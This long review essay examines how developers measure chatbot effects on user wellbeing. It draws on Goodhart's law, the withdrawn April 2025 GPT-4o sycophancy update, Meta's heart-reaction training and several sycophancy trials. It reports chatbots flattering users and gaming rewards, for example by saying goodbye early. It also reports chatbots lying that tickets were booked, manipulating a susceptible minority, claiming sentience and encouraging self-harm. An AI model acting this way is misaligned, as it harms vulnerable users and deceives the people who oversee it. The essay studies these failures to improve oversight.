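Many signals from users have their own weakness, which is that they record whether people feel pleased at the time. Fortune (2019) reported that when YouTube was trying to measure the quality of its videos, loyal viewers tended both to click "like" and to give glowing survey responses. The survey therefore partly repeated what the likes already measured.

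Retention, meaning whether users come back, can reward much the same flattery as a thumbs-up button, even though it looks more independent than a rating. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, ran tests with simulated users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Choosing replies only to make users agree with the chatbot produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that a balanced set of 26 signals did.

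Zhu and colleagues also found that signs of distress fell when they chose replies to improve users' attitudes towards the chatbot. They attribute the fall to users disclosing less rather than feeling better, because the users were writing shorter messages. A conversation classifier that counts expressions of distress would have recorded an improvement.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal.

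The eight candidates are an example of regressional Goodhart, because choosing the highest emotional-reliance score also meant choosing a favourable error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is also the easiest to correct, at least in principle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes' rule, which in the example means discounting a score of 2 to 1. The developer must first know how much of the variation in scores is error. A survey with independent errors can show this, because across all candidates the covariance between test scores and survey results equals the variance of true quality.

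In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a measure to values at which its relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary chatbots, those that more often suggest calling a friend may well have less dependent users. But if a chatbot suggested it in every reply, a widow who wanted to talk about her husband might conclude that nobody wanted to listen. *Embedded Agency* warns that such a failure can be invisible under weak optimisation and then appear suddenly. The fact that last year's models passed a check is therefore weak evidence about a model whose developer has optimised the same measure much harder.

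Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal. People with insomnia may chat late at night and feel worse the next day, so late-night use would correlate with poor wellbeing. If a developer blocked conversations after midnight, late-night use would fall to zero, but the same people would still lie awake. Asking them how they slept would expose the failure.

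In the last variant, adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals games the measure. Suppose a regulator requires companies to keep the share of flagged conversations below a limit. A company that cared mainly about growth could train its chatbot to change the subject whenever a user began to write something the classifier would flag. The flagged share would fall, but users would be just as attached. A questionnaire run by an outside organisation would be a better check than another classifier run by the company.

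### Using a check wears it out

A check protects users only if it sometimes changes a decision. But when a developer keeps revising a model until its survey results improve, the survey becomes part of the selection. Suppose a harmful model has a 10% chance of passing the survey by mistake. If the developer tries seven versions that are all still harmful, and the survey's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%.

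Choosing models by the average of the test score and the survey result still helps. If the errors are independent, the error in the average has a variance of 0.5, so a model with an average of 2 has an expected quality of 2 × 1 / 1.5, or 1.33, instead of 1. But the remaining 0.67 is error, and the developer has no unused measurement to expose it.

A check becomes unreliable faster the harder the developer optimises against it. Using a measure only for a yes-or-no decision at each release gives a training process very little to exploit, while training directly on the measure can exploit it thousands of times. Zhu and colleagues used the same mix of signals in two ways. When they used it only to pick the best of several candidate replies, simulated users became more positive and appreciative, with no significant rise in distress. When they used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, the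 average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and users disengaged more often, even though the reward penalised disengagement.

Another of their training methods produced a model whose replies collapsed into a repeated filler word, yet its predicted retention was still high. The prediction came from a different model than the training signal did, so it was nominally an independent check. Reading the simulated conversations revealed the problem.

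YouTube says it asks some viewers to rate videos, trains a model on their ratings to predict how everyone else would answer, and keeps some ratings out of the training to test the predictions. These held-out ratings should reveal when the predictions drift from what viewers say. But they come from the same survey, so they can't show whether people who give a video five stars are better off for having watched it.

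### Comparing the signals

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists qualities that make a metric useful, including speed, low cost and resistance to manipulation, and shows that they often conflict. The table applies similar criteria to the signals a chatbot developer could use. "Independence" means independence from the errors of the pre-release test. The entries are rough judgements, and the details of a particular measurement could change them.

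| Signal | Independence | Delay | Cost to game | Ease of attributing a change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test score | None, since this is the score to check | Hours | Low: train on similar prompts | High: every model gets the same prompts |
| Classifier rate in production traffic | Low to moderate: real users, but often the same policy and grader | Days | Low: reword replies or discourage disclosure | Moderate: the users may have changed too |
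| Users' ratings | Moderate: real people, but they judge on the spot | Minutes | Low: flatter the user | High for a single reply |
| Retention | Moderate: behaviour instead of opinion, but flattery can raise it | Days to weeks | Low to moderate: flattery or reminders to return | Moderate |
| Delayed questionnaire | High if it asks about life outside the chatbot | Weeks to months | High, though dropout can distort it | Low without random assignment |
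| Health outcome, such as treatment for depression | Highest | Months to years | Very high | Very low without random assignment |

The signals that are hardest to game are also the slowest and the hardest to attribute to a particular model. Loneliness depends on much besides the chatbot's replies, so it is hard to game, but it is also hard to tell whether a new model changed it. Random assignment solves much of this problem, but if 2% of users started treatment for depression in a year, a trial would need about 78,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative change in that rate.

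A fast signal would be much more useful if researchers had shown that it predicts a slow one. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a Chinese matchmaking service. A language model scored 60 sales conversations between human staff and customers on seven qualities, and the researchers compared the scores with whether the customer paid. The overall score had a correlation of only 0.27 with payment. The correlation was 0.37 for the score on finding out what the customer needed and 0.02 for the score on remembering earlier details.

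A purchase is a poor stand-in for wellbeing, and a pushy chatbot might increase sales while making users worse off. But the same method would be easy to apply to wellbeing. A developer could test which of the separate labels in an emotional-reliance measure predict a user's loneliness three months later. The test would need far more than 60 people. Chen and colleagues first tried 14 conversations and found, misleadingly, that better scores went with fewer sales, largely because the sample mixed human staff with an AI agent.

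### Should developers train on wellbeing measures?

If the goal is users' long-term wellbeing, it seems odd to measure it but train the chatbot on something else. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers should offer at least one optional mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and later to train them, once researchers had validated the answers.

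Critics may object that follow-ups are noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and say it should be optional and collect as little data as possible. They add that developers already affect people's lives by optimising for quick signals such as engagement, and nobody checks the results. Another objection is that a company would be imposing its own idea of a good life. They reply that users should choose the chatbot's mode, see its reasons when it challenges them, and be able to overrule it, but concede that default settings could still steer people.

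A harder problem is working out which replies affected the user. If Marta gets 20 replies from a chatbot every evening for three months, she receives about 1,800 before answering one questionnaire, and her answers don't show which ones mattered. Zhu and colleagues had this difficulty even with a much faster signal, whether users returned within days. When they optimised predicted return directly, predicted retention rose less than half as much as it did with their mix of signals, because the predictions barely differed between candidate replies. They also decided against using changes in depression scores because surveys burden users and too many people drop out.

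In practice, developers would probably train on a quicker measure meant to predict wellbeing. The options Anderson and colleagues suggest include signs in a single reply, such as whether it keeps sympathy separate from endorsement, and models that forecast the outcome from part of a conversation. Any of these would be another proxy, with errors that training could exploit.

A chatbot trained on the questionnaire itself could learn to persuade people that they are happy, or to drive away dissatisfied users before the follow-up. Suppose 30% of users are lonely and everyone answers. If half of the lonely users then stopped answering, the reported share would fall to 18% without anyone feeling better.

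A developer could still train a chatbot on wellbeing. A validated measure would probably be a better target than thumbs-up ratings, and even an imperfect target can produce real improvement. But the developer could no longer use that measure as a check and would need a different one that it doesn't train on. A second questionnaire to the same users would be a weak replacement, because a chatbot that persuaded people they were happy would improve their answers to both. The number of dinners someone ate with other people, or a willing relative's observations, would be harder to influence this way.

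Holding out several outcomes is safer than combining them into one number, since aggregation, as Mondal and Bhardwaj warn, can itself conceal harm.

### Rotating measures and separating graders

Developers can also make a measure harder to exploit by changing it during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a cheap grader that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger grader from another company regularly marked the same model's answers to a separate set of questions. In the medical run, the score from the training grader climbed to 72%, while the score from the stronger grader peaked at 31% and then fell. In the science run, leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the later fall in the stronger grader's score from 21.5 to 16.4 points but did not prevent it.

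Rotation works less well when several criteria reward the same shortcut. If three criteria all reward a mention of family and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together.

A stronger training grader also reduces the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that a medical model had just learned to satisfy, according to its training grader. The share that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. However, the model trained with the strong grader was also the one that lost when the judges stopped using the criteria, so separate graders are not enough if they all apply the same flawed policy.

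Manheim discusses remedies from outside AI, all with drawbacks. Keeping a metric secret prevents people from aiming at it, but they gradually work out what it is from what gets rewarded. A product team could learn a good deal about a hidden wellbeing survey from which models the company refused to release. Choosing the metric after the results are in also makes gaming harder, but it lets whoever chooses pick a flattering one, so someone without a stake in the release should choose.

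A developer could also set a minimum standard instead of seeking the best possible score. It might require that users of a new model be no lonelier after a month than users of the old one. This reduces the pressure to exploit the measure, but the minimum can become a target. Manheim gives the example of airlines, which responded to legal limits on crews' working hours by scheduling them as close to the limit as they could.

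## What happens when user signals are optimised

Developers have already trained chatbots on signals from real users. Most of these signals record approval, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, or engagement, such as whether people come back the next day. Neither measures how users fare, such as whether they make up with a friend after a quarrel. When developers optimised for approval, they generally got more of it. The best evidence on what else changed comes from an update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

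### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

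Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of w, the honest answer's lead is

(8 + 5w) − (7 + 9w) = 1 − 4w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once the weight w exceeds 0.25. At w = 0.2, the honest answer still leads by 0.2 points, so the new reward looks safe. A second change that favours the flattering answer by 0.3 points also looks safe when the developer tests it alone, but the two changes together put the flattering answer ahead.

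*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs the release from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

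The A/B test was a much weaker check than it seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. Any flattery that raised the reward would probably have raised the test result too. The offline tests couldn't correct for this. None of the ones OpenAI required for a release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

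Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it.

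### Which signal caught the fault

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. People immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. It told one user, who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

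The table combines the two accounts to show what OpenAI knew and when.

| Signal | Available | Result | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails from users to company leaders | March | Some people believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe | Leaders asked staff to look into it |
| Wellbeing study with MIT | March | The heaviest users fared worst | Shelved a proposal for break reminders |
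| Offline tests | Before release | Generally good | Released the update |
| A/B test | Before release | Users liked HH and returned more often | Released the update |
| Expert testers | Before release | The model felt slightly off | Overruled them |
| Complaints and early usage | Within two days of release | Obvious flattery | Withdrew the update |

Real use therefore exposed in two days a fault that the offline tests had missed, but ratings and return visits, which also came from real use, had wrongly suggested that the new model was better. One reason may be that users usually rate a single answer, and a single compliment is pleasant. People who posted their conversations online could see that ChatGPT praised everyone, including those with terrible ideas. Also, if 5% of users hated the new model and the rest mildly preferred it, the new model would win an A/B test, but 5% of ChatGPT's users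 could still post a great many complaints.

Public complaints drew attention to only the most blatant version of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. These included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5. The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot contributed to a crisis, but OpenAI could have monitored conversations for more of them. At the time, it was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but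 not for signs of distress.

The wellbeing study's evidence was much harder to game than a thumbs-up, but it had little immediate effect. The study gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. In the original Times article, employees recall that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The finding was easy to dispute because it was an observational result about heavy use, whereas the A/B test clearly answered the product team's question.

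Complaints can also push a developer in the wrong direction. When GPT-5 arrived, some users said that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and the message was linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Shortly before GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, and users were again objecting (Fortune, 2026). A developer that acted only on complaints would have removed the flattery in April and brought it back in August.

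OpenAI's two accounts of the episode propose different remedies. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The second commits OpenAI to testing for sycophancy before each release, running a trial phase with volunteers, and blocking a release over a model's personality even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The commitment to block releases is probably the more important remedy, because it lets people who weren't part of the training overrule a metric that was used in it. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone could be satisfied for years with a chatbot that had gradually replaced their friends.

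### Learning to manipulate a susceptible minority

Five months before the GPT-4o update, a laboratory experiment had produced a more extreme version of the same failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. After ordinary safety training, the chatbot at first behaved almost perfectly, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage these users. In another setting, users couldn't see that a booking tool had failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them that their tickets were booked.

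The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they had revealed about themselves. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

An average would hide this behaviour, just as it could hide strong attachment among a few heavy users, and a pre-release test with no susceptible users would miss it. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the models trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than before training. Production traffic has the advantage of including susceptible users in their true proportion, but their ratings wouldn't reveal the harm, because these are the users who click thumbs-up on the harmful replies. A developer would have to judge the replies by some other standard and look separately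 at the users most at risk.

Two remedies partly backfired. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve the benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and started talking people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

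The simulated users' traits were much easier to infer than real people's. The susceptible users had descriptions implying they were gullible or overdependent, although the effect didn't depend on that exact cue. Commercial training also combines users' ratings with many other rewards. The experiment is best read as proof that optimising for approval *can* produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is in a real product.

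### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Meta tried something similar on real users of its chatbot, Meta AI, with a gentler signal, the hearts that users can attach to replies. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. New users whose share of first-day replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts.

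The prediction worked well as a pre-release test. The researchers scored ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried each version, a match with production that few pre-release tests achieve.

Meta then added the prediction to the chatbot's reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

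| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart as they leave a chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The chatbot trained on hearts learned to say goodbye before the user did. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and when hearts had the highest weight in training, it sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

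The goodbyes were the most visible change, but they explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a reply containing "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% should increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. A developer who trained away the goodbyes would still have a chatbot whose personality had shifted towards whatever gets hearts. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotional reliance is also most likely.

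Here the pre-release score and the production signal rose together because the pre-release score was a prediction trained on users' hearts. Meta would have concluded from either one that the chatbot was improving. The decline showed only in separate scores for helpfulness and safety, even though both were part of the training reward. Han and colleagues advise using the heart score to approve a release only alongside other checks.

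The result also shows that approval differs from engagement, since a chatbot that keeps ending conversations may get more hearts while people use it less. Shorter conversations might have been good for Marta, who had started spending her evenings with a chatbot. Hearts and hours of use couldn't show whether they were, because neither measures whether she went to see her sister.

### How Claude's users rated worrying conversations

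Anthropic found that, among the rated conversations Sharma and colleagues had used to study trends, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and across subjects, so it doesn't merely reflect users rating personal conversations generously.

Ratings of conversations with signs of actual harm depended on whether the user seemed to have noticed the harm. When users had apparently acted on Claude's words, for example by sending a message that didn't sound like them, and regretted it, their ratings were well below average. When they had apparently adopted a false belief, their ratings were above average. If Claude persuades a man that his colleagues are plotting against him, he may well be grateful for the warning. Low ratings can therefore reveal harms that users recognise before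 the conversation ends, but users who have been successfully deceived tend to rate the conversation highly.

The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked, and because nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. But if people had found these conversations unpleasant, the ratings should have shown at least some of that, and they didn't.

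Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a preference model has the same bias. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the chatbot might take over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to produce such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model labelled the replies that supported disempowerment. Picking the reply that a standard preference model scored highest gave about the same share of disempowering replies as picking one at random.

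This result is better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But it also means developers can't rely on ordinary preference training to correct the problem. The evidence is fairly weak in both directions. The model that labelled the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, which could hide a real preference, and picking the best of 32 replies optimises much less strongly than a full training run.

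### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

Ratings from real use can't separate the effect of sycophancy from everything else that differs between conversations. To isolate that effect, researchers have to randomly assign who uses a sycophantic chatbot.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. The sycophantic chatbot approved about as often as commercial ones. Its users rated the quality of its answers 9% higher than the other group rated theirs, and said they were 13% more likely to return. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair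 the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group.

A warm, human tone made no significant difference to these judgements compared with a neutral, machine-like one. Making a chatbot sound less friendly, or testing it for gushing language, would therefore not solve the problem. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether they received balanced advice wouldn't necessarily reveal the sycophancy.

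The experiments compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, so some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. They measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the results don't show how many participants went on to apologise.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed both limits in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their main study assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. In session after session, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and understanding than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. Yet over the three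 weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent just as much time with other people but seem to have enjoyed it less. The researchers think the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, so human company no longer stood out.

The difference in satisfaction is small: if you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, so the difference needs to be confirmed in another trial. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with the neutral chatbot did. This supports the suspicion that disapproval explains part of the earlier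 results.

Even so, the trial measured approval and an outcome in the same people, and the two moved in opposite directions. A developer could easily copy this design. The trial found a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 400 people per group to detect. OpenAI's A/B tests could include that many volunteers willing to answer a few questions about their social lives three weeks later. A developer would find it harder to wait three weeks for the results after seeing good ratings on the first day.

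When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. If developers used an A/B test to choose the most popular version, everyone would get the sycophantic one, including the 45% who had chosen another.

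People can also recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated chatbots built to be high or low in sycophancy. The two sets of ratings differed by 2.3 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of the more sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of the less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. The chatbots were presumably more extreme than two candidate versions of ChatGPT would be, but the result suggests that users in OpenAI's A/B test could have reported the problem if asked whether the new model flattered them, as well as whether they liked it.

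### Fixes that came from real use

Developers can still use production data for training, but the risk depends largely on how they judge whether a reply was good. Suppose Marta gives a thumbs-up to the reply that criticises her sister. If the developer uses ratings as a reward, her click makes such replies more common. If the developer instead uses a classifier to find conversations like hers and asks clinicians what a better reply would have been, her conversation helps to correct the fault, regardless of how she rated the reply.

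OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 followed the second approach, using guides to good and bad answers that mental health experts had helped to refine. The update improved replies in production as well as on the test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had worked on the wellbeing study found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better but still struggled when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. For coding and research agents, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that improving on tests built from failures in real use led to safer behaviour in production.

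There is also some evidence that commercial pressure hasn't made chatbots steadily more flattering. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models from different dates on two measures and found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy. If developers had optimised for users' approval without restraint, the measures should have risen, so other rewards and deliberate fixes have probably offset at least some of the pressure.

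A fix can still be undone unintentionally. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. After the October improvement in emotional reliance, GPT-5.4 did worse in production than GPT-5.2. To know whether a fix has lasted, a developer has to repeat the measurement after every update, even one that nobody expected to affect how the chatbot treats lonely people. OpenAI, for example, had expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be fairly subtle.

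## Evidence from outside the developer, and duties to report

Almost everything outsiders know about users' conversations with released chatbots comes from the companies that run them. These companies hold the conversations, define what counts as a problem and choose which results to publish. Researchers can study hospital records, chat logs donated by users and posts on public forums without a developer's cooperation. These sources can show that a kind of harm exists and provide detail about it, but they can't show how common it is among users. Developers could report how common it is, but the laws passed so far barely require them to.

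### Psychiatric records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark looked for signs of harm in the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

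Thirty-eight patients are 0.07% of the total, but this isn't the rate of harm. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find a case only if the patient mentioned using one and a clinician recorded it using one of the search terms. Suppose chatbots had harmed 1% of these patients, or about 540 people. If half of them told a clinician, clinicians recorded a fifth of those conversations, and the search terms matched 70% of the resulting notes, the search would find 38. The 0.07% figure could also be too high, because some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

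The number of such notes rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that part of the rise is probably due to greater awareness among staff, and that the cases found are only a small part of the total. Hospital notes are very hard for a developer to manipulate, but a newspaper article can increase the number of recorded cases without anyone becoming more ill.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, it found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. That is 0.013% of patients, compared with 0.020% for the 11 cases of delusions in the Danish study. The overall Danish figure is about five times the Vanderbilt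 one, but it includes every kind of harm.

The chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients whose chatbot use was harmless. The risk may therefore be higher early in the illness, although clinicians may also ask more about a patient's recent life during a first episode.

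Bergson and colleagues write that their hospital figure of 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, which were 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The similarity means little because the figures measure different things. The hospital figure is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose notes link worsening psychosis to a chatbot. OpenAI's estimates are the shares of all users and of all messages in one week that show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause.

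Clinicians' impressions vary widely. John Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading about "AI psychosis" in the news. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), Torous says the wave never came, and warns that press reports may omit facts such as a family history of schizophrenia. Torous's experience doesn't contradict the hospital study, because at Vanderbilt's rate a clinic with 1,000 patients would probably see no cases in three years. But Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who reported seven such patients in a single year, a quarter of the number the search found across the whole centre in more than three years. Either that psychologist sees an unusually high number of these cases or the search missed a great many.

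Hospitals could estimate how many cases a search misses by comparing its results with a survey of clinicians. Suppose the search found 28 patients, the survey found 20, and 10 were on both lists. The search would have found half of the clinicians' cases, so the estimated total would be 28 × 20 / 10, or 56. This assumes the lists are independent. If the clinicians who write the fullest notes are also the ones who answer surveys, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

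Surveys of clinicians have a denominator, but it is easy to misread because it counts clinicians rather than patients. In a survey that Scientific American describes, 35% of more than 1,200 psychologists had patients who used AI as an additional therapist. If each psychologist saw 30 patients and the users were distributed randomly among them, 35% of psychologists would have at least one such patient even if only 1.4% of patients used AI this way.

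### Donated chat logs

Medical notes rarely record what the chatbot wrote, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Relatives supplied some of the logs. Many participants came through a support group, and journalists had already written about some of the cases. The language model Gemini 3 Flash labelled every message for 28 features, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

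The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4% of these, but encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%.

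All 19 logs contain delusions because the researchers left out logs that didn't. This is reasonable in a study of how delusional conversations develop, but it leaves no comparison group. If chatbots also flatter ordinary users in 70% of messages, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. The labelling prompts are public, so a developer could run them on a random sample of conversations with the same models and publish how the rates differ.

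Recruitment also affects what such a study can find. Someone who still believes that a chatbot is conscious and has chosen them for a mission is unlikely to volunteer for research on harm from chatbots. The sample therefore over-represents people who have recovered enough to see what happened and people whose relatives came forward. One of the 19 people studied had died by suicide.

Moore and colleagues also checked the model's accuracy as a classifier by reading every message it had flagged for violent thoughts. Only 82 of 133 flags were correct. In ordinary traffic, where real cases are far rarer, the share of wrong flags would probably be much higher. They recommend treating developers' prevalence figures with similar caution until someone has checked the labels by hand.

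Donated logs are useful for showing how a conversation goes wrong over weeks. They contain the long, troubled exchanges that public collections such as WildChat mostly lack. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer models by having each one continue 677 conversation histories from 18 people's logs, then checking the replies for behaviour associated with delusional spirals. Current chatbots still showed this behaviour. Because real people wrote the user's side, the test is more realistic than one with simulated users. But developers can train on these histories, as they can on any pre-release test.

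### Forum posts

Forums capture some people who have stopped using a chatbot and whom its developer can no longer observe. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) draws on 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. A language model assigned each post a main theme, with 176 posts about addiction, dependency and the displacement of relationships, and 153 about relapse, recovery and support. A developer's classifier could detect heavy use before a relapse, but it couldn't detect that someone had deleted the app and was struggling not to reinstall it.

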